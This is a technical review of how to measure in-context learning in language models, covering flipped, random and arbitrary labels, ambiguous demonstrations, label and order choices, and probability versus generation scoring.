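They called the slope β₁ the sensitivity. It was 0.309 across 17 classification datasets, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower performance by about 31 points. For a two-class task with that slope, random labels would lower it by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues had found. Yoo and colleagues compared the two scoring methods and found a lower average sensitivity with channel scoring. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across datasets, and the low slopes mostly came from tasks the model could hardly do.

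Their other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, relates the loss to the total benefit of the demonstrations:

ratio = (correct − random) / (correct − no demonstrations)

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 74% with random labels and 50% without demonstrations, the ratio of the loss from random labels to the gain from demonstrations is 6/30, or 0.2. A fifth of the benefit then depends on the labels being right. The ratio is useful alongside the raw loss because the same six-point loss would be three quarters of the benefit if demonstrations had raised the score by only eight points.

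The highest slope, 0.815, calls for caution because it comes from a hate-speech dataset in which one class is much more common than the other, so wrong labels also make the rare class look common. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the classes in the demonstrations for datasets like this, average sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Min and colleagues likewise found a smaller loss when they drew random labels in proportion to their frequency in the dataset. Shuffling the existing labels among the demonstrations avoids the problem because it keeps each label's frequency the same.

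In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) showed that accuracy can miss much of the effect. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gives the same answer, so accuracy doesn't change. They therefore measured log likelihood, the average log probability the model gives the right label. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt.

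On SST2, random labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's log likelihood by 0.51, which means the probability it gave the right label fell by about 40% on a typical item. The model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Smaller models almost always did worse too on tasks where they beat guessing. Kossen and colleagues gave several reasons why Min and colleagues' earlier result looked so different. The earlier study did not measure probabilities, mostly used 16 demonstrations although the damage grows with longer prompts, and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

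They also built a task from private messages that two of the paper's authors had sent each other. The models had to identify who wrote each message, and all except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than chance. This is strong evidence of in-context learning, since the pretraining data could not have shown how these two people write to each other.

The larger models learned to follow flipped labels more often than not, but they stayed less certain than with correct labels, and the gap levelled off without closing as demonstrations were added. When the labels were A and B, which letter stood for which class made no difference, and the models learned more slowly than with correct labels but faster than with flipped ones. Kossen and colleagues inferred that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. That conclusion may be too strong, because their models could read only short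 prompts by today's standards. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) later reported severe difficulty with swapped yes and no answers on a navigation puzzle, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model tested learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text.

### Separating the two abilities

Pan and colleagues turned these conditions into a way of measuring task recognition and task learning separately. Their formal definition describes a model that only recognises:

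p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

Here x is the query, y is its label, and the K pairs are the demonstrations. On the left the model is given the pairs, while on the right it is given only the inputs and labels as separate collections, with no information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, swapping the labels of two demonstrations never changes the prediction.

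A tester could check directly whether a model learns from the demonstrations by swapping labels between them and comparing the answers. But a swap also changes the order of the labels, and Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to demonstrations near the query. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of learning, so the test needs many different swaps.

Pan and colleagues compared average scores with correct, random and arbitrary labels. They used 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion), with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. In the main results, the arbitrary labels were numbers. Because even "0" suggests the negative class, they reassigned the numbers to the classes for every prompt.

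With random labels, accuracy stayed almost flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, accuracy started lower but rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label results. OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 needed only 16 to match their scores with correct labels, while LLaMA-65B stayed below its correct-label score. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose more slowly on language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

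These curves fit the idea of two abilities and explain much of the earlier disagreement. Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations and models of up to 13 billion parameters, where the performance gap between correct and random labels is small.

Pan and colleagues caution that the apparent learning may be a subtler kind of recognition. In the film task, a model might recognise sentiment and learn only the new names for it. It would score 90% with both arbitrary and flipped labels, as would the model in the table that learns everything from the pairs. None of the four kinds of label can distinguish these two models. Distinguishing them requires a task whose categories are new, like the messages used by Kossen and colleagues. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, approached the question with patterns of randomly chosen tokens, which models are unlikely to have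 memorised. The models could follow the patterns, but less well when the tokens were rare, so an unusual arbitrary label may lower a score even if the model can learn the mapping.

Copying is another possible explanation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling In-Context Learning* that models which do not recognise a task tend to repeat the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. If similar inputs usually share a label, a model that copies will look like one that learns in every row of the table. The tester can measure the accuracy that copying alone would achieve by running a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each query the most common label among its most similar examples.

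Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this comparison on political texts, using the training examples most similar to each query as demonstrations. The demonstrations raised Mistral-7B's scores substantially on two of three datasets, and the simple classifier achieved 74 to 93% of that gain. Similar demonstrations make copying especially effective, so the classifier's share would probably be lower with random ones.

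Later papers may also use "task recognition" in a different sense. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, use it to mean recognising which labels are possible. A model with only that ability would answer "positive" or "negative" at random and score 50% with random labels in the prompt, whereas a model with only task recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense would score 90%.

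### Confounds in each condition

Random labels remove information and also add false information. A model that follows the pairs will pick up accidental patterns, and Kossen and colleagues suggest that a capable model might notice that the answers are random and answer randomly too. A low score with random labels therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the task. Leaving the labels out also causes a problem, because the prompt no longer shows the format of an answer. This is probably why the models did about as badly as without demonstrations, or worse, when Min and colleagues tried it.

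Flipped labels cause problems when the prompt keeps its usual instruction. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight flipped demonstrations. Every sentiment prompt still began with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG. On SST2, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time with eight demonstrations. Krishna Kumar concluded that models in this size range cannot learn the flipped mapping.

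The prompt's instruction conflicted with its demonstrations, so the figure could equally come from a model that learned the mapping but followed the instruction half the time. Without demonstrations, the model classified 90.4% of the reviews correctly, so it would have agreed with the flipped labels on less than 10% of them. Eight demonstrations raised that agreement substantially. The paper's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match two different labels, so the rate is zero for any model, and the reported zero is not evidence about the models tested.

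Pan and colleagues used templates with wording such as "The sentiment is" or "Is this hate speech?" for correct and random labels, but minimal templates that did not indicate the task for arbitrary labels. The difference between the correct-label and arbitrary-label scores therefore combines the effects of removing the label names and removing the task wording. This confound does not affect the rise in the arbitrary-label curve, because the template stayed the same along it.

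Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, avoided the confound by using minimal templates in all three settings. They followed models through pretraining and found that the random-label and arbitrary-label scores often moved in opposite directions, for some models more than half the time. They describe this as competition between the two abilities. But two unrelated scores would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the result gives more support to the idea that the conditions measure different things than to the idea that one ability suppresses the other.

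### Crossing instruction with label type

The best remedy is to run every label type both with and without the instruction, changing nothing else. The instruction and the demonstrations are worth treating as separate factors because Davidson and colleagues found that models process them with largely different internal components. Wei and colleagues already tested label names and arbitrary labels with and without the instruction, and adding random and flipped labels completes the set. These invented scores for a two-class task, in per cent, show how to read the results.

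| Labels | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94 | 92 |
| Random | 91 | 80 |
| Flipped | 40 | 55 |
| Arbitrary | 90 | 78 |

Each subtraction below changes one factor.

| Subtraction | Result in points | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct − arbitrary, no instruction | 92 − 78 = 14 | Help from meaningful label names |
| Arbitrary − flipped, no instruction | 78 − 55 = 23 | Harm from names that contradict the pairs |
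| Correct − random, no instruction | 92 − 80 = 12 | Value of right pairs plus damage from wrong ones |
| Arbitrary, with − without instruction | 90 − 78 = 12 | Help from the instruction when labels have no meaning |
| Correct, with − without instruction | 94 − 92 = 2 | Help from the instruction when names reveal the task |
| Flipped, without − with instruction | 55 − 40 = 15 | Harm from an instruction that contradicts the pairs |
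| Arbitrary without instruction − guessing | 78 − 50 = 28 | What the model gets from the pairs alone |

Accuracy falls by 94 − 78 = 16 points between the full prompt and the fully stripped one, but these two scores alone can't show how much of the loss is due to the label names. Removing the names lowers the score by 4 points if the instruction stays and by 14 if the instruction is already gone. The loss is large only when both are missing because they carry much of the same information. Removing the instruction lowers the score by 2 points when the names are present and by 12 when they are absent, so the overlap is 12 − 2 = 10 points.

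For the last subtraction, 50% is the right baseline only if the model always gives one of the two labels. If it sometimes writes something else, its accuracy from guessing will be below 50%. Rerunning the arbitrary-label condition with the labels shuffled among the examples measures the baseline, because the format is the same and there is nothing to learn.

Accuracy can also differ between correct and flipped names for reasons other than meaning, such as a preference for one of the two words. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) controls for this. The experimenters disturbed the models' internal activity in one of two ways, and the models had to learn from demonstrations to tell which. The experimenters subtracted accuracy with swapped names from accuracy with correct names, then did the same with neutral labels such as X and Y, where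 a swap should make no difference. Qwen3-32B learned better only with the correct names, and Gemma4-31B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. On the film task, a tester could swap foo and bar in the same way and subtract any gap from the difference between correct and flipped names.

The instruction should, if possible, describe the task without naming the labels. "Decide whether each phrase is positive or negative" makes the model more likely to answer "positive" or "negative" when the labels are foo and bar, and it contradicts the examples when their labels are flipped. "Judge whether the reviewer liked the film" describes the same task without naming a label, so the tester can use it unchanged in every condition. If the instruction has to list the permitted labels, the version without an instruction should list them too. Otherwise, the comparison measures the effect of the list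 along with that of the task description.

A tester may want to study conflicts between the instruction and the demonstrations, such as when a company revises its category definitions but keeps its old labelled examples. Mishra and colleagues set up such conflicts by attaching every written definition to a different label. When the demonstrations kept their old labels, Mistral-7B's agreement with the new scheme, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.025. Relabelling the same demonstrations to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the dataset. The definitions and texts were the same in both versions, so the demonstration labels account for the whole difference. To isolate the effect of the definitions, the tester would change them and keep the relabelled demonstrations fixed.

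With ten templates and 200 test items, all eight conditions take 16,000 prompts per model. If that is too many, the tester can run four conditions, using correct and arbitrary labels, each with and without the instruction. These take 8,000 prompts and still separate the effect of the label names from the effect of the instruction. The most useful condition to add is flipped labels without an instruction, which shows how strongly the model follows the usual meaning of the names. Every condition should use the same test items, the same demonstration inputs in the same order, and the same layouts.

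## Choosing demonstrations and labels that make the task learnable

A stripped prompt is a fair test only if its demonstrations determine the task. The four lines of the film example don't fully determine it, because "foo marks praise" and "foo marks phrases with the letter e" both fit them. A model that adopts the spelling rule has learned from the demonstrations, but its answer is scored as wrong whenever the two rules give different labels.

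### Rules that fit by chance

Suppose half of all texts have some yes/no feature that has nothing to do with the task, such as an even number of words. The chance that this feature matches the labels of n demonstrations perfectly, in one direction or the other, is

2 × (1/2)^n

With eight demonstrations, an irrelevant feature has a 1/128 chance of fitting all the labels. But texts have many features. Among 100 irrelevant ones, an average of 0.78 will fit all eight labels, and if the features are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one does.

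| Demonstrations | Chance that one feature fits | Expected number among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 1/32,768 | 0.003 |
| 32 | 1/2,147,483,648 | 0.00000005 |

Thirty-two demonstrations practically eliminate these accidents. Features that tend to accompany the right label are harder to rule out. A feature that agrees with the label on 80% of texts fits all the demonstrations in 17% of prompts with eight demonstrations and in less than 0.1% of prompts with 32. A feature that agrees on 95% of texts still fits all 32 in 19% of prompts, although a model that uses it instead of the real rule loses only five points of accuracy.

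When several rules fit, 100% accuracy may be out of reach for any learner. The best a learner can do is weigh the remaining rules by how plausible they are and give each new text the label with the most weight behind it:

ceiling = average over test items of the highest P(label | demonstrations, item)

If two equally plausible rules remain and they disagree on half of the test items, the ceiling on expected accuracy is 75%. If one rule is nine times as plausible as the other, the ceiling rises to 95%. The ceiling therefore depends on how plausible a learner should have found each rule before seeing the demonstrations, and most people would consider a rule about sentiment much more plausible than one about the letter e.

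An invented task lets researchers calculate exactly how accurate an ideal learner would be. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a company's policy for sorting messages. Each rule picks two of six properties and requires each to be present or absent, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 equally likely rules, and the prompt includes this information. If messages that meet the rule go into category A, seeing one message in A leaves 15 of the 60 rules possible. A new message that matches the first on five of the six properties meets 10 of those 15, so an ideal learner answers A and is right two times in three. A broad written note cuts the 60 rules to 20 before the first demonstration, and a specific note cuts them to 2.

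Nobody can list every rule that might sort film reviews, so testers have to estimate the ceiling for that task. Apart from sampling error, the ceiling is at least as high as the best score any model reaches on the same stripped prompts. The tester can run the strongest model available and keep adding demonstrations until its score levels off. If that suggests a ceiling of 90% for a two-class task where guessing scores 50%, a model that scores 78% has covered 28 of the 40 points between guessing and the ceiling, or 70%.

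Ambiguous demonstrations can greatly lower a model's score. In an experiment in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model had to pick the even number from each list. Its accuracy was 0% with demonstrations such as [2,5] → 2 and [4,3] → 4, which also fit the rule "pick the first number". Accuracy was 94% when the second demonstration was [3,4] → 4, which doesn't fit that rule. The model scored 0% because it followed the first-number rule, so the score isn't evidence that it failed to learn.

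Demonstrations of ordinary tasks can also fit more than one rule. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the example of English verbs whose present and past forms are identical. The pair "put" and "put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In translation from English to French, "menu" is ambiguous in the same way because it is spelled the same in both languages.

Adding demonstrations helps only if they rule out other possible tasks. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, on average, further context reduces ambiguity or leaves it unchanged. To guarantee this for a particular addition, the proof requires the added text to fit the leading task at least as well as any other. Tong and colleagues tested prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations on two tasks, matching countries with sports and companies with people. They compared demonstrations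 that several rules could explain with demonstrations that pointed to one rule. Those that pointed to one rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the difference generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

### People and models on ambiguous prompts

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark in which two features could explain the label of every sentence. Its six features are grouped in three pairs, such as whether the sentence mentions a person or an animal and whether the place is indoors or outdoors. Which feature determines the label, and which of its values is labeled X, varies at random between prompts.

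```
The hawk is in the canyon -> X
The director is in the museum -> Y
The hiker is in the meadow ->
```

X could stand for animals or for outdoor places, and the hiker is a person outdoors. In the first experiment, the prompt had two demonstrations like these and an instruction that either named the feature or replaced its name with "[category withheld]".

When the prompt didn't name the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected from the design. Some base models scored lower because they wrote other letters, such as Z. People got every item right when the hidden feature was negation, probably because a "not" stands out. Focusing on "not" would mislead them when the other feature in that pair was the right one. When the prompt named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained with human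 feedback, came close. All the other models did poorly, including the base GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

The second experiment always withheld the name but gave up to 20 labelled sentences in which the two features varied independently. Here text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants, who scored about the same as two base models. Every model scored well below an "oracle" that guesses until the examples rule out one feature and is always right afterwards.

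The oracle's accuracy is slightly below the true ceiling. After one labelled sentence, two readings remain, and each further sentence has an even chance of separating them. Until one does, the readings agree on half of all new sentences, and an ideal learner doesn't have to guess on those. The ceiling after n examples is therefore 1 − (1/2)^(n+1), which is 75% after one and 97% after four. After 20 it is practically 100%, so ambiguity can't explain the errors models made there. Human accuracy also underestimates the ceiling, since people made errors even when the examples had settled the task. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that some participants were tired or distracted.

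The researchers then fine-tuned the base GPT-3 on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Tuning on a control version of the data, in which only one feature varied within each prompt and nothing was ambiguous, brought no improvement. Because the format and sentences were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the model tuned on ambiguous prompts had learned to use demonstrations to choose between readings.

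Asking a model which rule it followed is an unreliable check. After 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could sometimes name the withheld category, especially religious leaders and proper nouns, but mostly failed to name the other features, including ones they classified well.

Tamkin and colleagues also found this kind of ambiguity in a realistic prompt. It contained two demonstrations, each creating online storage in a Japanese data centre for a person with a Japanese name. For people with other names, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose a different location, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One more demonstration with a name of the same origin almost removed the problem.

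### Which reading models prefer

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured these preferences in two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0, and two features explained the labels equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 might be a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 an unfavourable restaurant review. The models were then tested on 1,200 texts for which the two features predicted different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

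Both models were strongly biased toward sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. They differed on tasks that compare two texts. When the labels could indicate either whether one sentence follows from another or whether the text comes from a government document or fiction, davinci's predictions matched the genre 87.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% for text-davinci-002. Neither model had a clear bias on comments that could be sorted by toxicity or by the group they mention.

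To test whether evidence could override a model's preference for one feature, Si and colleagues replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that only the intended feature could explain. A learner that uses all the evidence should then identify the intended feature. When that feature was the less usual one, the rate at which text-davinci-002 followed it rose from 30.5% to 51.6%, averaged over tasks. Labels named after the feature, such as "short" and "long", helped slightly more, raising the rate by 24.4 points. An instruction raised it by 24.2 points on text-davinci-002 but lowered it by 2.4 points on davinci.

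A model can follow the wrong rule even when the prompt determines the task. A failure should count against the model only in that case, and not when the prompt is ambiguous. The tester can tell whether a prompt is ambiguous only by checking the demonstrations first.

These models are now several generations old, and their preference for sentiment may be partly due to the labels. The sentiment prompts always used 0 for negative and 1 for positive, which matches the negative association of "0" that Pan and colleagues had to work around. Si and colleagues corrected for a model's general bias toward one label, but that correction doesn't remove an association between a label and a class.

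### Choosing the labels

Pan and colleagues counter such links by randomly reassigning labels to classes for every prompt, so that "0" stands for praise as often as for complaint. Suppose a model scores 84% when "0" means complaint and 70% when it means praise. A tester who used only one assignment would report one of these scores without knowing the other. With a new assignment for each prompt, the score averages 77%, and the 14-point gap between the two assignments shows how strong the link is. The same precaution is useful for labels like X and Y or foo and bar, since nobody can be sure that a label is free of associations.

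Pan and colleagues got consistently better results on the largest GPT-3 and on OPT-66B when the labels were numbers or letters than when they were symbols such as "@" and "#". They suspect that numbers and letters are more natural labels because they are more common in pretraining text. This agrees with what Niu and colleagues found for rare tokens. Results from studies that use different arbitrary labels therefore aren't directly comparable.

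Models read text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, so a label may be one token in one model and two in another. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 reads "objective" as a single token but splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive". The paper compares only the first tokens, which works for this pair but would fail for "very positive" and "very negative", because they begin with the same token. Single-token labels avoid this problem. The tester should check that each label is a single token in the tokenizer of every model being compared, including the space before it in the prompt, because "foo" with and without the space can be different tokens.

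Finally, the labels should be ones the model has not already practised with. Wei and colleagues assembled about 300,000 symbols (integers, combinations of letters, and words). They used about 30,000 for symbol tuning and tested the models only with the others, so no model could gain from having seen a particular label during tuning. Outsiders don't know what most models were trained on. Programmers have used "foo" and "bar" as placeholders for decades, and many published prompts use them as labels, so a test should include other pairs as well. Randomly drawn words may not be arbitrary for the task, since a list of 100,000 English words will contain some, like "awful", that express sentiment and so are unsuitable labels for a sentiment task.

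### Balance, order and number

Equal numbers of demonstrations per class are the safest choice for a test without instructions or label names. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* instead matched the proportion of demonstrations in each class to its share of the dataset and found that this improved accuracy. That makes sense for building a good classifier, but in a test the model can use the proportions to guess the common answer more often, which can raise its accuracy even if it hasn't learned what separates the classes.

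Random draws can also leave out a class, and a model is unlikely to use an arbitrary label that isn't in its prompt. With eight demonstrations from two equally common classes, one prompt in 128 has only one label. If one class makes up 90% of the data, 43% of prompts contain only that class. With eight demonstrations from four equally common classes, as in AG News, 38% of prompts are missing at least one class.

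The order of demonstrations strongly affected the accuracy of early models. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of the same four film phrases on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Across the 24 orders, scores on the smallest and largest GPT-3 models in the study had a correlation of only 0.05. No pattern of positive and negative examples worked well on every model.

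Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every phrase the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick better orders without any labelled data. They had the model write new phrases, predicted labels for them under each order, and kept the orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the classes. This raised accuracy by a relative 13% across eleven datasets. Correcting the label probabilities also raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

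More recent models vary much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on open-weight models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation averaged 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so order mattered nearly as much as the choice of demonstrations. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations (2.3 points against 2.0). All the prompts had at least eight demonstrations and used the datasets' own labels. The spread could well be larger with four demonstrations and arbitrary labels.

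Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order with about 250 labelled examples, but that is far more than the few demonstrations the model is supposed to learn from. Perez and colleagues pointed out the same problem with choosing the wording. The order also wouldn't carry over to other tasks, since the best order for one mathematics benchmark did no better than an average order on another. A tester is better off averaging over random orders. The simplest way is to draw new demonstrations in a new order for each test item, then use the same demonstrations in the same order for that item in every condition.

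One demonstration per class is too few. When Wei and colleagues gave Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned model, one per class with arbitrary labels and no instruction, it did significantly worse than guessing. They suggest that it hadn't recognised the symbols as possible answers. Four per class was their standard setting. For two classes that makes eight demonstrations, which by the earlier calculation still leaves room for accidental rules, so it is worth running 16 and 32 as well. (Some models go on improving well beyond that.)

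### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied the extreme case of imbalance, where every demonstration has the same label. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to name an animal from a description, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models identified dogs at most 12% of the time, and four of the six never did. With balanced labels, they got 51 to 86% right. The low figures cover only dog descriptions. A model that always answered "cat" would still score about 50% over both animals.

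Liu describes this as a failure in which the models treat the labels they have seen as the only possible answers. But "always answer cat" is a valid reading of such a prompt. If cats and dogs are equally common, a task of naming the animal produces eight "cat" answers in a row once in 256 prompts, while a task of always answering "cat" produces them every time. The demonstrations therefore multiply the odds in favour of the constant answer by 256. Liu accepts that a Bayesian learner, which weighs tasks in this way, would take them as strong evidence for a constant answer.

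For this reason, Liu's main argument rests on another condition. Liu gave four models eight demonstrations whose labels were drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" without regard to the animal. Liu expected a Bayesian learner to treat these labels as uninformative and return to "dog" and "cat". The models instead assigned 42 to 67% of their probability to the five nonsense labels and less than 0.2% to "dog".

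That is hardly a mistake either, since all eight answers in the prompt are nonsense words and a person who had to continue the list would probably write another nonsense word. Between a third and more than half of the probability went to words outside the demonstrated set, which suggests that the demonstrations did not establish a closed list of answers. When the demonstrations in a four-animal version used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Qwen3-8B did worse on dogs but didn't rule out the missing label. It gave "dog" a probability of 0.41 and named dogs correctly 46% of the time, compared with 0.82 and 92% when the demonstrations included dogs.

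Liu also found that in Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time before later layers replaced it with the demonstrated label. Liu argues that no Bayesian learner would work out the right answer and then discard it. However, a model that recognises the animal and then follows a constant rule might produce the same pattern.

The effect of position is better evidence of an error. One corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when placed just before the query, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. A single exception disproves a constant rule regardless of its position, so a learner that weighed all the demonstrations equally would have responded in both cases. Even if this behavior isn't an error, a prompt with only one label tests how a model interprets an unusual prompt, so its results shouldn't be averaged with the others.

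### Checklist

1. List the rival rules that could plausibly explain the labels, such as length, punctuation, capital letters, common words, topic and source. Have a program reject any set of demonstrations that one of them fits perfectly. With eight demonstrations and 100 independent rivals, nearly half of all draws pass.
2. For the rivals a model is most likely to prefer, include at least one demonstration in each class that contradicts them.
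3. Use equal numbers per class and at least two of each. Run 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations if they fit.
4. Choose labels of one type that are single tokens in every model under test. Discard any with a meaning related to the task or a known role in the model's tuning.
5. Draw a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt, and compare the scores under each assignment.
6. Draw new demonstrations in a new order for every test item, and keep them the same across conditions.
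7. Count how often the model gives each label. If one label takes nearly all the answers, check order and balance before concluding that the model can't learn the task.
8. Estimate the ceiling and report it next to the score, along with how it was estimated.

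## Scoring the answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A tester has to turn those probabilities into an answer of "foo" or "bar", and the choice of rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. Using prompts with no instruction or demonstrations, Pecher and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy on film reviews for the base LLaMA-3.1-8B under label-probability scoring and 4.1% under generation scoring.

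### Reading probabilities and reading text

In label-probability scoring, the tester runs the model on the prompt up to the last arrow, looks up the probability of each candidate label as the next token, and takes the more probable label as the answer, without having the model generate any text. If a label has several tokens, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

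Suppose that after "not-so-funny ->" the model gives "foo" a probability of 0.0003 and "bar" 0.0002. The tester records "foo", although the model would write neither word 99.95% of the time. A score of 69.2% is well above guessing on two roughly equal classes, so very small probabilities can still carry information. Pecher and colleagues regard such choices as essentially random, which seems too pessimistic.

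In generation scoring, the model writes freely up to a length limit, and a program searches the text for a label. Fluent text that only continues describing the film gets no credit. This is how a score can fall to 4.1%, even though guessing between the labels would give about 50%.

The search rule needs as much care as the prompt. Pecher and colleagues assigned no label when the text contained more than one. Under that rule, a base model that correctly writes "bar" and then continues the list with an invented phrase labelled "foo" gets no credit. Cutting the text at the first line break avoids this. Arbitrary labels bring their own accidents, since a careless search for "bar" also finds "barely" and "embarrassing", so the program should match whole words. (A second model can judge the text, as Hua and colleagues had one do, but a one-word label rarely needs a judge.)

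Some providers don't return probabilities, which settles the choice of scoring method. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could get them for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and not at all from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or two reasoning models. This was enough for its multiple-choice questions, because the answer letters were nearly always among the 20. But on a stripped prompt, a label with a probability of 0.0002 could easily be missing from the top 20.

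When label probabilities and generated text are both available, scoring both on the same prompts is worthwhile. If the right label has the highest probability among the labels but doesn't appear in the text, the problem is probably the format of the answer.

Accuracy can still depend on a prompt's wording when models are scored without generating text. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return probabilities over a list of options instead of writing an answer, so the scores involved no parser. One task was to set the priority of a support ticket by a stated rule. The accuracy of Jev, a commercial model, varied by 24 points depending on how the rule was worded.

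### When other words take the probability

Label-probability scoring can pick a wrong option even when the model gives high probability to a correct answer that isn't listed. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of the rest, so "puddle" can score highest.

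Their correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:", with the question left out.

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral text)

Rare phrases have a small denominator, so rarity alone no longer lowers their scores. In theory, the ratio ranks answers by how probable each one makes the question, which is the channel scoring Min and colleagues used.

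Without demonstrations, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the set of common-sense questions that includes the bath example. On ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases, whose high prior probability had helped the model choose them.

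To show that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions. The model now scored one fixed sentence after each possible answer, so different wordings no longer competed. Plain and corrected scoring then gave identical results, as they must when the scored sentence is always the same. The researchers conclude that competition had been lowering the plain scores. The GPT-3 results hardly support this, since removing the competition changed plain accuracy by 0, +1.0, −0.2 and −1.6 points across the four model sizes. The correction clearly helps on many tasks, but perhaps for other reasons.

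A simple check shows when competition could have mattered. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, add up the probability of all the listed answers. Whatever is left over can't change the result if

1 − total on the listed answers < probability of the top answer − probability of the second

With a probability of 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, still below 0.55. The foo/bar prompt above fails the check badly, because 0.9997 − 0.0002 = 0.9995 is left over and the labels differ by only 0.0001.

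Demonstrations help a model put more probability on the listed answers. When instruction-tuned models saw the answer choices and two demonstrations, competition from other wordings of the same answer could have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of three datasets. But higher probability on the listed answers didn't always improve accuracy. For the base models OPT-30B and GPT-3 curie, adding the choices to the prompt raised that probability but substantially lowered accuracy.

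Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" change the problem because they have no synonyms. The model may put the rest of its probability on "Foo" with a capital letter, on an ordinary continuation of the sentence, or on "positive" and "negative". The tester can count "Foo" as "foo". But a model that writes "negative" when the labels are "foo" and "bar" has probably recognised the task without adopting the labels. Adding the probability of "negative" to that of "bar" would credit the model with a mapping it may not have learned, so these answers should be counted separately.

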